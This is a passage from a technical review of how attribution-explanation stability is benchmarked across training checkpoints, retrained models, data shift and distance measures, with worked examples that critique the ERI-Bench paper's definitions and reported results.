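According to the text, these results show that MCIR correctly merges the duplicate, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT split the attribution, and mutual information and HSIC inflate it. The published table has no row for MCIR, so it doesn't support the claim about that method.

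Checking the other claims requires the sensor's score before duplication, which the table also lacks. Integrated Gradients gives the two axes a total of 0.82. If the single axis originally scored 0.82, the explainer preserved the total and split it almost equally, but if it scored 0.42, duplication nearly doubled the total score for the same information. The same uncertainty applies to mutual information and HSIC, although their definitions imply that an exact copy gets the full score again.

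R_dup doesn't resolve this, because the paper gives no formula for it. It isn't the ratio of the two scores, which would be 0.95 for Integrated Gradients and 0.90 for HSIC. If higher values are better, the random explainer gets a perfect score. If lower values are better, SHAP does best, even though Sengupta and colleagues single it out elsewhere for failing under redundancy. The difference between the scores on the two axes is smallest for the random explainer and largest for HSIC, yet both have an R_dup of 1.00.

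The model also needs an extra input for the duplicated axis, and the paper doesn't explain whether retraining or a fixed rule determined how the model used it. A repeat of the experiment could use the mixture (1 − λ)x + λc with several values of λ and record the sensor's score before duplication. If it reported the change in the total score separately from the division between the axes, readers could apply whichever target suits their purpose.

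## Training checkpoints and retrained models

A stability test can also keep the input the same and change the model. Sengupta and colleagues measure the effect with ERI-M, both for checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training, and for models retrained from different random seeds. Teams also fine-tune or update models that are already in use. Each kind of change needs its own protocol:

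| Change | What to fix | What to compare |
|---|---|---|
| Successive checkpoints of one training run | First and last checkpoint, spacing, number of checkpoints, learning rate | Each checkpoint with the next |
| Retraining with new seeds | Training data and settings, number of models, the random steps that the seed controls | Every pair of models, or each model with the average |
| Fine-tuning or updating a deployed model | Starting weights, new data, layers to train, length of training | The new model with the deployed one |

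The protocol must state how close the models' predictions have to be to each other, because an attribution should change when the prediction changes.

### Checkpoint schedules

Let A₁, …, A_K be the attributions of the same input at K successive checkpoints. The drift is the average distance between neighbours:

Δ_M(x) = (d(A₁, A₂) + d(A₂, A₃) + … + d(A_{K−1}, A_K)) / (K − 1)

ERI-M is then 1/(1 + Δ_M), as for the other components.

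Suppose the attribution of a single feature rises steadily from 0 to 1 during training. Five evenly spaced checkpoints give four steps of 0.25, so the drift is 0.25 and ERI-M is 0.80. With the same training run and explainer, three checkpoints give a score of 0.67 and two give 0.50. The score for K checkpoints is 1 − 1/K, so a team could reach 0.99 by saving 100 of them.

Adding up the distances instead of averaging them solves the problem for a steady change, since the total is always 1, but not for an attribution that fluctuates. An attribution that alternates between 0 and 1 every epoch (a full pass through the training data) has an ERI-M of 0.50 with a checkpoint every epoch and a perfect 1 with a checkpoint every second epoch. The test is therefore worth repeating with a different checkpoint spacing.

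The starting checkpoint affects the score because a model learns most in its first epochs, when its attributions ought to change. If the drift is 0.5 per step for the first ten steps and 0.05 for the next forty, ERI-M is 0.88 over the whole run but 0.95 if the first ten steps are excluded. A protocol could start at the first checkpoint whose predictions match the final model's within a set tolerance.

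A model can change by different amounts over the same number of epochs. Many training procedures lower the learning rate towards zero, so the last checkpoints have nearly the same weights. Sengupta and colleagues prove that if an attribution changes at most in proportion to the change in the weights, the average change in the weights limits the attribution's drift. Comparing only checkpoints from the end of training can therefore give almost any smooth explainer a high stability score.

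The definition of ERI-Bench includes checkpoint schedules but gives no starting epoch, spacing or number of checkpoints. The distance for ERI-M also varies within the paper. A summary table lists the mean absolute difference divided by the length of the first attribution, but the checkpoint experiment uses the cosine similarity between the average attributions of neighbouring checkpoints. Cosine similarity compares only direction, so a change from (6, 2) to (12, 4) scores the maximum of 1, while the ERI formula with Euclidean distance gives 0.14.

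This makes the main results hard to interpret. For Integrated Gradients, Sengupta and colleagues list 0.68 on brain recordings, 0.32 on motion data and 0.93 on electricity demand. The results table labels these numbers as drift, where lower is better, but the appendix treats them as ERI-M scores, where higher is better. If they are scores, the explanations are most stable for electricity demand. If they are drift, the corresponding scores are 0.59, 0.76 and 0.52, and the explanations are least stable for electricity demand. The numbers are more likely to be scores, because SHAP's value on motion data is −0.29, which is impossible for a distance or for 1/(1 + Δ) but possible for a cosine similarity.

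### Choosing a checkpoint with ERI-M

Sengupta and colleagues propose using ERI-M to choose between checkpoints with almost the same validation loss, the model's error on data held out from training. In a preliminary test on simulated electricity data, ERI-M and the lowest loss selected the same checkpoint. They then trained a forecasting LSTM from ten seeds:

| Epoch with lowest loss | Epoch chosen with ERI-M | Seeds | ERI-M of each seed |
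|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 0, 1, 4, 7, 8 | 0.949, 0.851, 0.939, 0.811, 0.845 |
| 15 | 15 | 6 | 0.932 |
| 5 | 10 | 3 | 0.895 |
| 5 | 15 | 5 | 0.940 |
| 10 | 15 | 2 | 0.897 |
| 15 | 5 | 9 | 0.912 |

The ten scores average 0.897, but the paper reports 0.908. According to the text, the two choices match for seven seeds, but the table shows six matches, and the text itself lists four exceptions.

Even six matches are weak evidence that low loss and stable explanations occur together. Always choosing epoch 5 would have matched the lowest-loss epoch for seven seeds. The two columns would match for about five seeds on average even if they were unrelated, because epoch 5 is so common in both.

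For the four exceptions, Sengupta and colleagues report that ERI-M was significantly higher at the chosen checkpoint and that the loss was within 1–2% of the minimum. The table includes neither the losses nor the ERI-M of the rejected checkpoints, so readers can't check how much stability the choice gained. All the chosen epochs are also early, and the paper reports that the variation between seeds narrows only after about epoch 50.

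### Comparing models without an order

The ERI-M formula compares neighbours, which makes sense for checkpoints but not for seeds, because seed 3 is no closer to seed 4 than to seed 9. Suppose four retrained models give a feature attributions of 0, 0, 0 and 1. The score depends on how the tester compares them:

| Comparison | Average drift | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbours, with the odd model first or last | 0.33 | 0.75 |
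| Neighbours, with the odd model in between | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| All six pairs | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Each of the others with one of the three matching models | 0.33 | 0.75 |
| Each of the others with the odd model | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Every model with the average attribution, 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.73 |

Comparing all pairs of models removes the dependence on order, and the result equals the average of the neighbour comparison over every possible order. Four models form 6 pairs, but a hundred form 4,950. Comparing each of the hundred with the average attribution takes only 100 comparisons.

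*Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (2026) compared every pair among four networks trained from different seeds to solve vehicle-routing problems. Two networks agreed on the most important node in the problem only about half the time. They agreed more often on the most important family of features, 95–99% of the time for one type of network but only about 63% for others. Part of this increase is expected because there are fewer families than nodes. A protocol should therefore specify whether it compares single features or groups.

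The ERI-M definition limits the distance between two models' weights. This is a poor way to decide whether retrained models are similar enough to compare, because networks trained from different seeds usually have very different weights even when they behave alike. For example, swapping two hidden units along with their connections reorders the weights without changing any output or input attribution. A limit on the difference in predictions would work better for retrained models.

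### Measuring sensitivity to training randomness

Two classifiers with the same accuracy can make different predictions. If each is right on 85% of the inputs in a yes/no task, they can disagree on as many as 30% of them, which happens when they have no mistakes in common.

In *Consolidating Explanation Stability Metrics*, Bogaert, Descampe and Standaert trained 200 copies of CamemBERT, a French language model, to separate news reports from opinion pieces. They kept the 100 most accurate copies, whose best and worst accuracies did not differ significantly, and explained only texts for which all 100 predicted the same class. Requiring no significant difference in accuracy is a fairly loose condition, because with 1,000 test texts, a gap of 1.8 percentage points around 90% accuracy would still count as insignificant.

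Earlier work by the same group had measured stability with a signal-to-noise ratio. The signal is the variance of the average scores across words, and the noise is each word's variance across models, averaged over the words. This ratio can miss a reversal in the ranking. Suppose a text has two words:

| Case | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Same ranking | (1, 2) | (3, 4) |
| Opposite rankings | (1, 4) | (3, 2) |

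In both cases the first word's scores are 1 and 3 and the second word's are 2 and 4, so the two cases have the same signal and the same noise. Bogaert and colleagues instead correlate each model's attribution with the average attribution. When the rankings agree, both correlations are 1. When they differ, Model A gets 1 and Model B gets −1. Correlation misses some differences too, since it treats (1, 2) and (3, 4) as the same explanation even though every score differs by 2. Bogaert and colleagues recommend using it to compare many settings and then looking at how each word's score varies in individual texts.

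The average is calculated from 90% of the models and correlated with the other 10%, so that no model is compared with an average that includes it. This is repeated until every model has been in the 10%.

Training only the final classification layers made explanations much more stable than training the whole network. Bogaert and colleagues took each model's seven highest-scoring words from a 51-word text. Across the 100 partly trained models, these lists contained only ten different words, while across the fully trained models they contained most of the words in the text. A retraining protocol therefore has to specify which layers get new weights.

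A benchmark protocol should specify which random steps vary between retrained models. A seed usually controls the initial weights, the order of the training data and dropout together. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) varied them separately and measured how many of the top features two models shared. Changing the data order or dropout generally left more overlap than changing the initial weights. On images, a stricter threshold for near-optimal performance hardly changed the overlap, so requiring models to have more similar accuracy may not make their attributions more similar.

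Many studies also draw a new data split for every seed, which adds another source of change. *The Attribution Impossibility* reports an experiment with 50 models in which 37% of feature pairs had an unstable order when every seed had its own split, compared with 23% when all seeds used the same training and test data. The paper attributes about 63% of the instability to training randomness and the rest to the choice of test inputs. But a new split also changes the training rows, so the rest reflects changes in both the training data and the test inputs. Testers could separate these effects by changing the training rows while explaining the same test inputs.

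### Clusters of explanations

An average drift can hide how models differ. In *EvoXplain*, Bensmail (2026) trained 200 small neural networks on each of five splits of the Adult income data. Networks within a split shared an architecture, training rows, preprocessing and SHAP background, and differed only in initial weights, data order and dropout. Bensmail averaged each network's SHAP attributions over test inputs near the decision boundary, scaled each average to length 1, and searched the 200 vectors from each split for clusters.

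The networks formed two clusters on every split, although accuracy stayed at about 85%. The reported entropies imply that the smaller cluster contained between 34% and 41% of the networks. On one split, capital gains had a strongly negative score in one cluster and a weakly negative score in the other. Two networks from different clusters both assigned the same person a probability of 0.500, but the explanations differed. On a breast cancer dataset, the networks formed a single cluster.

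Averaging across clusters can produce an attribution that describes none of the models. For example, Dash, the method recommended in *The Attribution Impossibility*, returned (4, 4) for models with attributions of (6, 2) and (2, 6). Bensmail calls such an average a "ghost explanation".

The evidence for two separate clusters is weaker than the evidence that explanations vary. Bensmail accepts a division into clusters if its silhouette score is high enough. The score approaches 1 when points are much closer to their own cluster than to the nearest other cluster. On the Adult data it ranged from 0.41 to 0.57, but points spread evenly along a line, with no gap, score higher (0.63) when split in the middle. In Bensmail's own experiment with logistic regression on the breast cancer data, changing the strength of regularisation, the penalty on large weights, moved the attributions along a continuous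 path, and the method still reported two clusters.

Bensmail also argues that the differences can't be noise from SHAP, because SHAP returns the same values whenever the model is the same. Only versions of SHAP that don't sample at random, or that reuse the same random seed, do this.

The choice of inputs may also affect the results. Bensmail used inputs near the decision boundary, where small differences between models matter most. Bogaert and colleagues used inputs on which 100 models agreed, which favours easy cases. They also saw possible clusters in plots of their explanations, but left the question open. Reporting results for both kinds of input, together with the distribution of all pairwise distances, would make it easier to tell clusters from a continuous spread.

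### Updating a deployed model

When a team updates a model, it is natural to compare the new version with the one in use, as in Elangovan and Ting's test of fine-tuning. The prediction-invariance condition then applies to the two models' predictions for the same input.

If new data prompted the update, the tester must decide which data the explainer uses. Baniecki and colleagues distinguish between explaining the new model with the old data and explaining it with the new data. Suppose the bank's weight for income rises from 3 to 3.3 while the average income rises from 2 to 2.5. For an applicant with an income of 4, SHAP originally attributes 3 × (4 − 2) = 6 points to income. After the update, this attribution rises to 3.3 × (4 − 2) = 6.6 with the old data as background, but falls to 3.3 × (4 − 2.5) = 4.95 with the new data.

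Retraining from scratch adds the effect of a new seed. A team can estimate this effect by training several models on the old data and measuring the distances between them. If two of these models typically differ by 0.4 and the updated model differs from the deployed one by 0.5, the seed alone could account for most of the change.

A large difference between a classifier's explanations and those of a reference model can be useful information about the classifier rather than a fault in the explainer. In *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*, Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) compare image classifiers with a reference model to find shortcuts, such as relying on signs of a patient's sex to make a diagnosis. They train the reference on data balanced by sex, rank the regions of each image by attribution and take each region's median rank over the test set. They report that the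 correlations between these rankings are stable across seeds.

### Whether rankings of methods persist

Attributions can change during training without changing which method does best. Duan, Li and colleagues examined this in *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (2024), which introduced the benchmark Meta-Rank. They ranked eight attribution methods by faithfulness, using a pixel-removal test. Their 26 test cases combined four image datasets, six networks and two removal orders, with either the highest-scoring or the lowest-scoring pixels removed first.

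The rankings varied widely between cases. Duan and colleagues call two rankings strongly correlated if their rank correlation is above 0.8. Rankings met this standard in only 2 of 18 comparisons between networks, 5 of 18 between datasets, and none of the 9 between the two orders of removal.

Meta-Rank combines the cases into a single score per method. For each pair of methods, it takes the share P of cases in which one beats the other and converts it to log-odds, log(P / (1 − P)). It then finds scores whose differences match these values. For example, winning 20 of 26 cases corresponds to a difference of 1.2. The formula fails if one method wins every case, because the log-odds are then infinite. Gradient times input came first with 2.32, just ahead of Integrated Gradients with 2.07, and deconvolution, an older method, came last with −3.97.

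The ranking was much steadier within a training run. Duan and colleagues compared epochs 50, 100, 150 and 200 of a ResNet-18 trained on aerial and satellite images. For both orders of removal, the ranking at epoch 200 differed by a single change from those at epochs 100 and 150, and by slightly more from the one at epoch 50. The learning rate declined over the run, so the later checkpoints may have been nearly the same model. The result also covers only the order of the methods by faithfulness, which could stay the same even if every method's attributions changed considerably between checkpoints.

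## Shifts in the data and over time

The data a model receives can change after training. Electricity demand varies with the season, a hospital may start to treat younger patients, and a sensor can slowly lose accuracy. Only the distribution of the inputs changes in a covariate shift, while in concept drift the relationship between the inputs and the correct answer changes as well.

If the model, baseline and background set are fixed, a shift in the data does not change the attribution of any given input, apart from variation due to random sampling. It changes only the mix of inputs, so a test of data shift compares two groups of attributions.

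### Describing a shift

A protocol should state the kind of shift, its severity, whether the model stays fixed, and whether each shifted input has an unshifted counterpart.

| Kind of shift | How to state its severity | Same inputs before and after? |
|---|---|---|
| Season | The periods compared and the distance between their distributions | No |
| Population | The sources compared and the distance between their distributions | Usually not |
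| Sensor fault | Offset, noise or length of the gap | Yes, if the tester simulates the fault |
| Image corruption | Type and strength, such as JPEG quality 40 | Yes |

*Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues, 2026) specifies simulated sensor faults in unusual detail. The benchmark gives each forecasting model 96 hours of readings and alters them in one of eight ways, with a severity between 0 and 1. At full severity, drift adds an offset of 0.75 standard deviations, noise has a standard deviation of 1, and a gap in the data covers half the window. For most faults, the number of affected channels also grows with severity, up to half of those eligible. The forecasting target stays the same, so any extra error comes from the fault.

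The benchmark measures forecasting errors, but testers could also compare attributions on the same pairs of histories. Windmann and colleagues chose the maximum severities to make datasets comparable rather than estimating them from how often faults occur. They therefore advise checking a model against a system's own recorded faults before using it on that system.

For a real shift, testers must measure its severity from the data. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, and the Wasserstein-1 distance is the average distance that values must move to turn one distribution into the other. If every applicant to the bank has an income of 2 and all incomes rise by 0.01, the KS statistic is 1, its maximum, but the Wasserstein-1 distance is only 0.01.

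Sengupta and colleagues use the Wasserstein distance to bound drift. If an attribution changes at most L times as much as its input, the drift in ERI-D is at most L times the Wasserstein distance. In the bank's model, L is 3, the weight for income. If every income rises by 0.5, the drift is at most 1.5, which equals the drift in the earlier SHAP example with the old background set.

### Average and paired drift

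ERI-D compares the average attribution before the shift with the average attribution after it:

Δ_D = d(average of E(x), average of E(x′))

Here x comes from the old data and x′ from the new. The appendix describes a different calculation as typical of ERI-Bench. It pairs n old inputs with n new ones and averages the distances:

Δ_pairs = (d(E(x₁), E(x′₁)) + … + d(E(xₙ), E(x′ₙ))) / n

The pairs can be given by the data, drawn at random or chosen by a matching rule.

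These calculations can give very different results. Suppose a model returns a sensor reading, which is +1 for half the inputs and −1 for the rest. Gradient times input then gives each input an attribution equal to its reading. If someone reconnects the sensor the wrong way round, every sign swaps. The average attribution is 0 before and after, so the drift is 0 and ERI-D is 1. But each attribution has changed by 2, so pairing every input with its own shifted version gives a score of 0.33.

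With random pairs, half of the attributions match and half differ by 2, so the expected drift is 1 and the score is 0.5. The result would be the same if nobody had touched the sensor. The table also includes a shift that triples every reading, and a matching rule that chooses the pairs with the smallest total distance:

| Calculation | Drift with no shift | Drift when signs swap | Drift when values triple |
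|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between averages | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Each input with its shifted version | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Random pairs | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Closest pairs | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The distance between averages misses both shifts because the changes cancel out. With Euclidean distance, this distance can never exceed the average distance between pairs, so the main definition of ERI-D always gives a score at least as high as the paired version. Random pairing counts ordinary differences between inputs as drift. Testers can estimate how much these differences add by randomly pairing inputs from two samples of the old data.

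The same inputs are not available before and after a change of season or population, so the closest pairs of inputs are more informative than the averages. These pairs still can't reveal the swapped signs, because the attributions as a group have not changed.

### When attributions should shift

The 2025 paper *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* describes a shift that changes the attributions but not the distribution of predictions. Its example uses a model that adds two features. In the old data, the first feature is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the second between 1 and 2. In the new data, the ranges are swapped.

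With a baseline of zero, the average attribution changes from (0.5, 1.5) to (1.5, 0.5), so ERI-D is 0.41. The new attributions are correct, since the first feature now contributes more. The change in attributions is useful because someone who monitors only the model's predictions would miss the shift.

Completeness forces a minimum drift in average attributions, just as it does for individual attributions under input noise. If the average prediction changes by c, the average attribution vector over d features must move by at least c/√d. A method can therefore have a low ERI-D because its attributions correctly describe the new data, so a protocol needs to include a reason why attributions should have stayed the same under its chosen shift.

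Sengupta and colleagues suggest that ERI-D should be close to 1 for smooth explainers when energy demand drifts with the seasons, but they report no measurement to support this. They give values for ERI-S, ERI-R, ERI-T and ERI-M, but not ERI-D, in their main experiments and their comparison across datasets. They also omit ERI-D from their summary of distances and normalisations. The Norwegian electricity data span several years, so comparing winters with summers would be a natural first test.

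### Explanations over time

ERI-T measures how much attributions change along a sequence of T inputs:

Δ_T = (d(E(x₁), E(x₂)) + … + d(E(x_{T−1}), E(x_T))) / (T − 1)

ERI-T is then 1/(1 + Δ_T). The protocol has to fix the time between inputs, because recording a smooth process more often makes each step smaller and raises the score. Saving checkpoints more often has the same effect on ERI-M.

Some changes in explanations over time reflect real changes in what the model relies on. For example, an electricity model might rely on temperature while buildings are heated and on the time of day afterwards. Sengupta and colleagues write that explanations should change abruptly only at regime changes like this one or at other structural changes in the signal. The ERI-T formula still counts these jumps as drift.

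Suppose a sequence has 100 hourly readings, and the heating goes off halfway through. Explainer A returns (1, 0) before the change and (0, 1) after it, which correctly describes the model. Its single jump of 1.41 gives an average drift of 0.014 and an ERI-T of 0.986. Explainer B misses the change and its output moves by 0.01 at every step, so it scores 0.990 and ranks above A.

A protocol can avoid this by marking regime changes in advance. It would calculate ERI-T separately for each stretch between the marks, where A scores 1 and B still scores 0.990. It would also report how far the attributions move at the mark, which is 1.41 for A and 0.01 for B. If the model uses a window of past readings, the attributions may take several steps to adjust, so the mark should cover a short period.

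The marks for regime changes should come from a source other than the attributions, such as maintenance logs or the activity labels in motion data. Otherwise a tester could excuse any jump in the attributions as a regime change.

Sengupta and colleagues also present a theorem that limits ERI-T when inputs change quickly and both the model and the explainer respond to them. The theorem fails for a model whose internal state is a running total of its inputs, if that state is used as the attribution. When the inputs alternate between +1 and −1, they change by 2 at each step, so the theorem implies that the attribution drifts by at least 2 on average. But the total alternates between 1 and 0, so it drifts by only 1. The error is in the proof, which compares each new state with the state that the previous input would have produced, instead of with the previous state.

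Their ERI-T results are also ambiguous. For Integrated Gradients on brain recordings, the results table lists a drift of 0.0236, and the text gives the corresponding score of 0.9769. For electricity demand, the table lists a drift of 0.9486, but the appendix gives a score of about 0.95 to 0.97, so the table entry appears to already be a score.

The random explainer's values are below 0.01 on all three datasets. If these were drifts, random attributions would be more stable than those of Integrated Gradients, SHAP or DeepLIFT. They make more sense as cosine similarities, which are close to 0 for unrelated vectors. The appendix also lists cosine as the distance for ERI-T. If they are similarities, Integrated Gradients gave almost unrelated explanations for neighbouring brain recordings, and the score of 0.9769 comes from treating a similarity as a drift.

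The appendix is inconclusive. In one place, Sengupta and colleagues treat the brain recordings as non-sequential and report a low average ERI-T of 0.58, but elsewhere they describe the explanations as temporally coherent.

### Attributions under a real shift

Ozechi (2026), in *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?*, tested explanations on a public dataset of card transactions. The model was an Isolation Forest, which splits the data at random and flags transactions that take only a few splits to separate from the rest. The explainer, ExIFFI, assigns importance to the feature used at each split, and assigns more when the split leaves the transaction in a much smaller group.

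Ozechi trained one model on the earliest 60% of transactions, kept it fixed, and split the rest into four consecutive windows of 59,054 transactions each. Between 54% and 70% of the 376 features had shifted significantly in each window, although the largest KS statistic for any feature was only 0.225. Two tests detected no significant concept drift, but this doesn't rule it out, particularly because only 3–4% of the transactions were fraudulent.

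The feature rankings were fairly stable, with rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.83 between neighbouring windows. The paper doesn't report the correlation between two samples from the same window, so it is hard to say how much the shift contributed to the remaining differences.

To measure faithfulness, Ozechi replaced each transaction's five highest-scoring features with their medians from the training period and recorded the relative change in the anomaly score. A larger change means that the features mattered more to the model. The study repeated this with models trained on each of the four windows:

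| Training data | Window 1 | Window 2 | Window 3 | Window 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest 60% | 0.0349 | 0.0337 | 0.0327 | 0.0317 |
| Window 1 | 0.0328 | 0.0308 | 0.0306 | 0.0293 |
| Window 2 | 0.0335 | 0.0290 | 0.0308 | 0.0304 |
| Window 3 | 0.0314 | 0.0286 | 0.0295 | 0.0303 |
| Window 4 | 0.0306 | 0.0290 | 0.0290 | 0.0289 |

For the fixed model, faithfulness fell by 9.1% between the first and last windows. Ozechi attributes this to the shift in the inputs and concludes that stable rankings don't guarantee faithful explanations. That conclusion is sound, but the table is weak evidence that the shift caused the decline. If it had, the model trained on window 4 should be most faithful on window 4, but its faithfulness is lowest there. The test may give lower values on later transactions, whatever data the model was trained on.

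The study also found that the original model's explanations were less faithful to updated models than those models' own explanations. The original explanations were still informative, since they produced 72–77% of the change in score that the updated models' own explanations did, with no clear trend across the windows.

Ozechi also argues that monitoring detection performance isn't enough to reveal a loss of faithfulness. In this experiment, however, detection performance and faithfulness fell together. The fixed model's F1 score, a measure of detection accuracy, dropped from 0.27 to 0.20. The findings cover one dataset, one kind of detector and one explainer.

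### Shifts caused by masking features

Replacing features with medians also shifts the data, because the altered transactions may combine values that never occur together. The faithfulness tests that replace pixels have the same problem.

Hooker and colleagues introduced remove-and-retrain (ROAR) in 2019 to separate the effect of losing important pixels from the effect of the data shift that removing pixels causes. The tester computes attributions for the training and test images, removes the highest-scoring pixels from every image, and trains a new model from scratch on the masked training images. Because the new model was trained on masked images, low accuracy on the masked test images should mean that the explainer found the important pixels. Many popular explainers did no better than random removal.

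*Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (Yang, Akhtar and colleagues, 2024) points out that masking changes the input distribution, and that retraining to correct for this changes the model being explained. The new model may rely on pixels that the original ignored, in which case an explainer that described the original correctly scores lower.

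*Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, AAAI 2026) identifies a further cause of ROAR's poor results, which it calls the Sign issue. ROAR removes the pixels with the highest positive scores first, so pixels with strongly negative scores remain, and these can still contain a lot of information about the correct class.

Suppose a classifier chooses between husky, wolf and car, which start with equal raw scores. Fur adds 1 to the raw score for husky and 2 to the raw score for wolf. The probability of husky then falls from 0.33 to 0.24, so fur gets a negative attribution for husky even though it raised husky's raw score. ROAR leaves the fur in the image, and the retrained model can use it to rule out a car.

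Ranking pixels by the absolute value of their scores removes such features earlier. But a retrained model can still classify images using redundant pixels that the original model ignored. Cai and colleagues therefore prefer to keep the highest-scoring pixels, remove the rest and retrain. High accuracy then means the explainer found useful pixels.

They also propose a variant, KAFT-C, which retrains only the model's final classification layer and so leaves most of the original model unchanged. With 10% of the training data and 10% of the epochs, it is about 100 times faster than full retraining.

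Cai and colleagues first compared the plain gradient, SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image) and Integrated Gradients on three small image datasets, removing 90% of the pixels. Under ROAR, all three methods did worse than random removal, and Integrated Gradients ranked from first to last depending on the dataset and model. When the test kept the highest-scoring pixels instead, Integrated Gradients ranked first every time.

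On ImageNet, they compared accuracy after keeping the highest-scoring pixels with accuracy after removing the pixels with the largest scores of either sign. The result is the area between the two accuracy curves, and a larger area is better:

| Explainer | ResNet50 | Swin Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothed Integrated Gradients | 30.07 | 30.05 |
| Integrated Gradients | 21.50 | 3.31 |
| Expected Gradients | 20.73 | 15.59 |
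| Gradient times input | 13.04 | 2.14 |
| SmoothGrad | 9.58 | 14.43 |
| Plain gradient | 2.84 | −5.02 |

Expected Gradients draws its baselines from training data, and the smoothed version of Integrated Gradients adds noise along the path. Plain Integrated Gradients ranks second on ResNet50 but fourth on the Swin Transformer, which has a different architecture. Cai and colleagues suggest that contributions may cancel along its straight path. For f(x₁, x₂) = (x₁ − x₂)², the gradient is zero along the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), so both features get a score of zero although each affects the output.

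The Sign issue is a convincing flaw in ROAR, but the case for the replacement tests is partly circular. Cai and colleagues expected, for theoretical reasons, that Integrated Gradients would win, and they counted its wins on the small datasets as support for their tests. When it did badly on the Swin Transformer, they looked for the fault in the explainer. The test may also favor Integrated Gradients because it replaces removed pixels with the same baseline that the explainer uses.

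Yang and colleagues instead test explainers on a model whose predictions depend on a known feature, as Bastings and colleagues did with shortcut words. They train the model on images with a hidden trigger pattern, so that the trigger controls the prediction. They then replace the highest-scoring pixels with those from the clean image and check whether this undoes the trigger's effect. The model stays fixed during the comparison, and the restored pixels come from a real image. But an explainer that finds an artificial pattern may still do badly on the subtler features that an ordinary model uses.

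## Distance measures, sampling error and combined scores

Once a tester has recorded attributions before and after a transformation, they choose a distance measure, take enough measurements and, if the score has several components, combine those components. Each step can change which explainer ranks highest.

### Two changes to one attribution

Suppose an explainer gives four features the scores (6, 2.1, 2, 1.9). After some noise is added, the scores become (6, 1.9, 2, 2.1), which reverses the order of the three smallest. In a second test, every score doubles instead, to (12, 4.2, 4, 3.8).

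| Measure | Small scores reverse | All scores double |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance | 0.28 | 6.93 |
| Cosine distance | 0.0008 | 0 |
| Spearman's ρ | 0.2 | 1 |
| Kendall's τ | 0 | 1 |
| Jaccard index of the top two | 0.33 | 1 |

The first two rows are distances, where 0 means no change, and the others are similarities, where 1 means no change. Cosine distance is 1 minus the cosine similarity. The Jaccard index divides the number of features in both top-two lists by the number in at least one. *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the two rank correlations for d features as

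ρ = 1 − 6 Σᵢ (Rᵢ − R′ᵢ)² / (d(d² − 1))

τ = (C − D) / (d(d − 1)/2)

Here Rᵢ and R′ᵢ are feature i's ranks before and after the change, C is the number of feature pairs that keep their order, and D is the number that reverse it.

Euclidean distance is much larger for the doubling of the scores than for the reversal. The other measures show no change when the scores double, and the rank correlations drop sharply for the reversal. A bank that tells applicants how many points each feature contributed needs to know about the doubling. If it only lists the two main reasons for a decision, the reversal matters more, because the second reason is now a different feature. But scores of 2.1 and 1.9 are nearly tied, and rank measures penalize a swap between near-ties as much as any other swap.

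*Uncertainty Gating* ranks features by the absolute value of their scores, which hides changes of sign. It would treat (6, −2) and (6, 2) as the same explanation, although the second feature lowers the output in one and raises it in the other.

The Jaccard index ignores the order within the top list. *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?* (2025) therefore also uses average overlap, which averages the shared fraction of the top one, the top two and so on. If the two features in a top-two list swap places, the Jaccard index stays at 1 but the average overlap falls to 0.5. Rank-biased overlap works similarly but gives more weight to the top of the list. *Are Your Explanations Reliable?* (2023) preferred it after a simulation with 50,000 orderings of 50 features, in which the other measures returned zero similarity for more than half. Zero is a fair value for two unrelated orderings,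 but if two poor matches both score zero, there is no way to tell which is closer. Rank-biased overlap has a parameter p, between 0 and 1, that controls how much the top features count (*The Effect of Similarity Measures on Accurate Stability Estimates*, 2024), so a protocol has to state its value.

Values from different measures aren't on the same scale. *Ranking Under Uncertainty* (2012) makes this point about top-k overlap and a version of Kendall's τ that gives the share of pairs in the same order in both rankings. For two unrelated rankings of ten features, that share averages 0.5, while the overlap of the top three averages 0.3.

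### Units and normalisation

The score 1/(1 + drift) depends on the units of the attribution because it adds the drift to a constant. Multiplying every attribution by ten raises a Euclidean drift of 0.1 to 1 and lowers the score from 0.91 to 0.50, although the explanation is no less stable.

This matters most when explainers have different units. Integrated Gradients returns scores in units of the model's output, permutation importance in units of its error, and mutual information in bits or a similar unit. ERI-Bench compares all three. Here is an invented example:

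| Explainer | Length of attribution | Drift | Score | Drift divided by length | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 10 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.1 | 0.91 |
| Permutation importance | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.2 | 0.83 |

Permutation importance has the lowest raw drift only because its values are small. Dividing drift by the attribution's length removes the units and reverses the order. However, the same noise then produces a larger score when the attribution is short, as it did for the bank's average-applicant baseline.

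Sengupta and colleagues prove that replacing a distance d with a·d + b, where a is positive, preserves the ranking of explainers for a given input. The proof requires the same a and b for every explainer, so it doesn't cover the table above. They note that the result fails for nonlinear changes. In the earlier example, explainer A's attribution moved by 0.2 on each of five perturbations and B's by 0.8 on one of them, so B had the lower average distance. With squared distances, A has the lower average, 0.04 against 0.13.

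Rescaling all attributions by the same factor can change how explainers rank if the tester averages scores over inputs. Suppose each score is 1/(1 + drift), and explainer C drifts by 0.5 on each of two inputs, while D drifts by 0 on one and 1.2 on the other. Their average scores are 0.67 and 0.73, so D ranks higher. If all attributions were ten times smaller, the averages would be 0.952 and 0.946, and C would rank higher. Averaging the drifts before converting them to a score avoids this problem.

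The ERI components also use different distance measures. The doubled attribution above would score 0.50 under the rule for ERI-S (Euclidean distance divided by length), 1 under that for ERI-T (cosine distance) and 0.70 under that for ERI-M (mean absolute difference divided by length).

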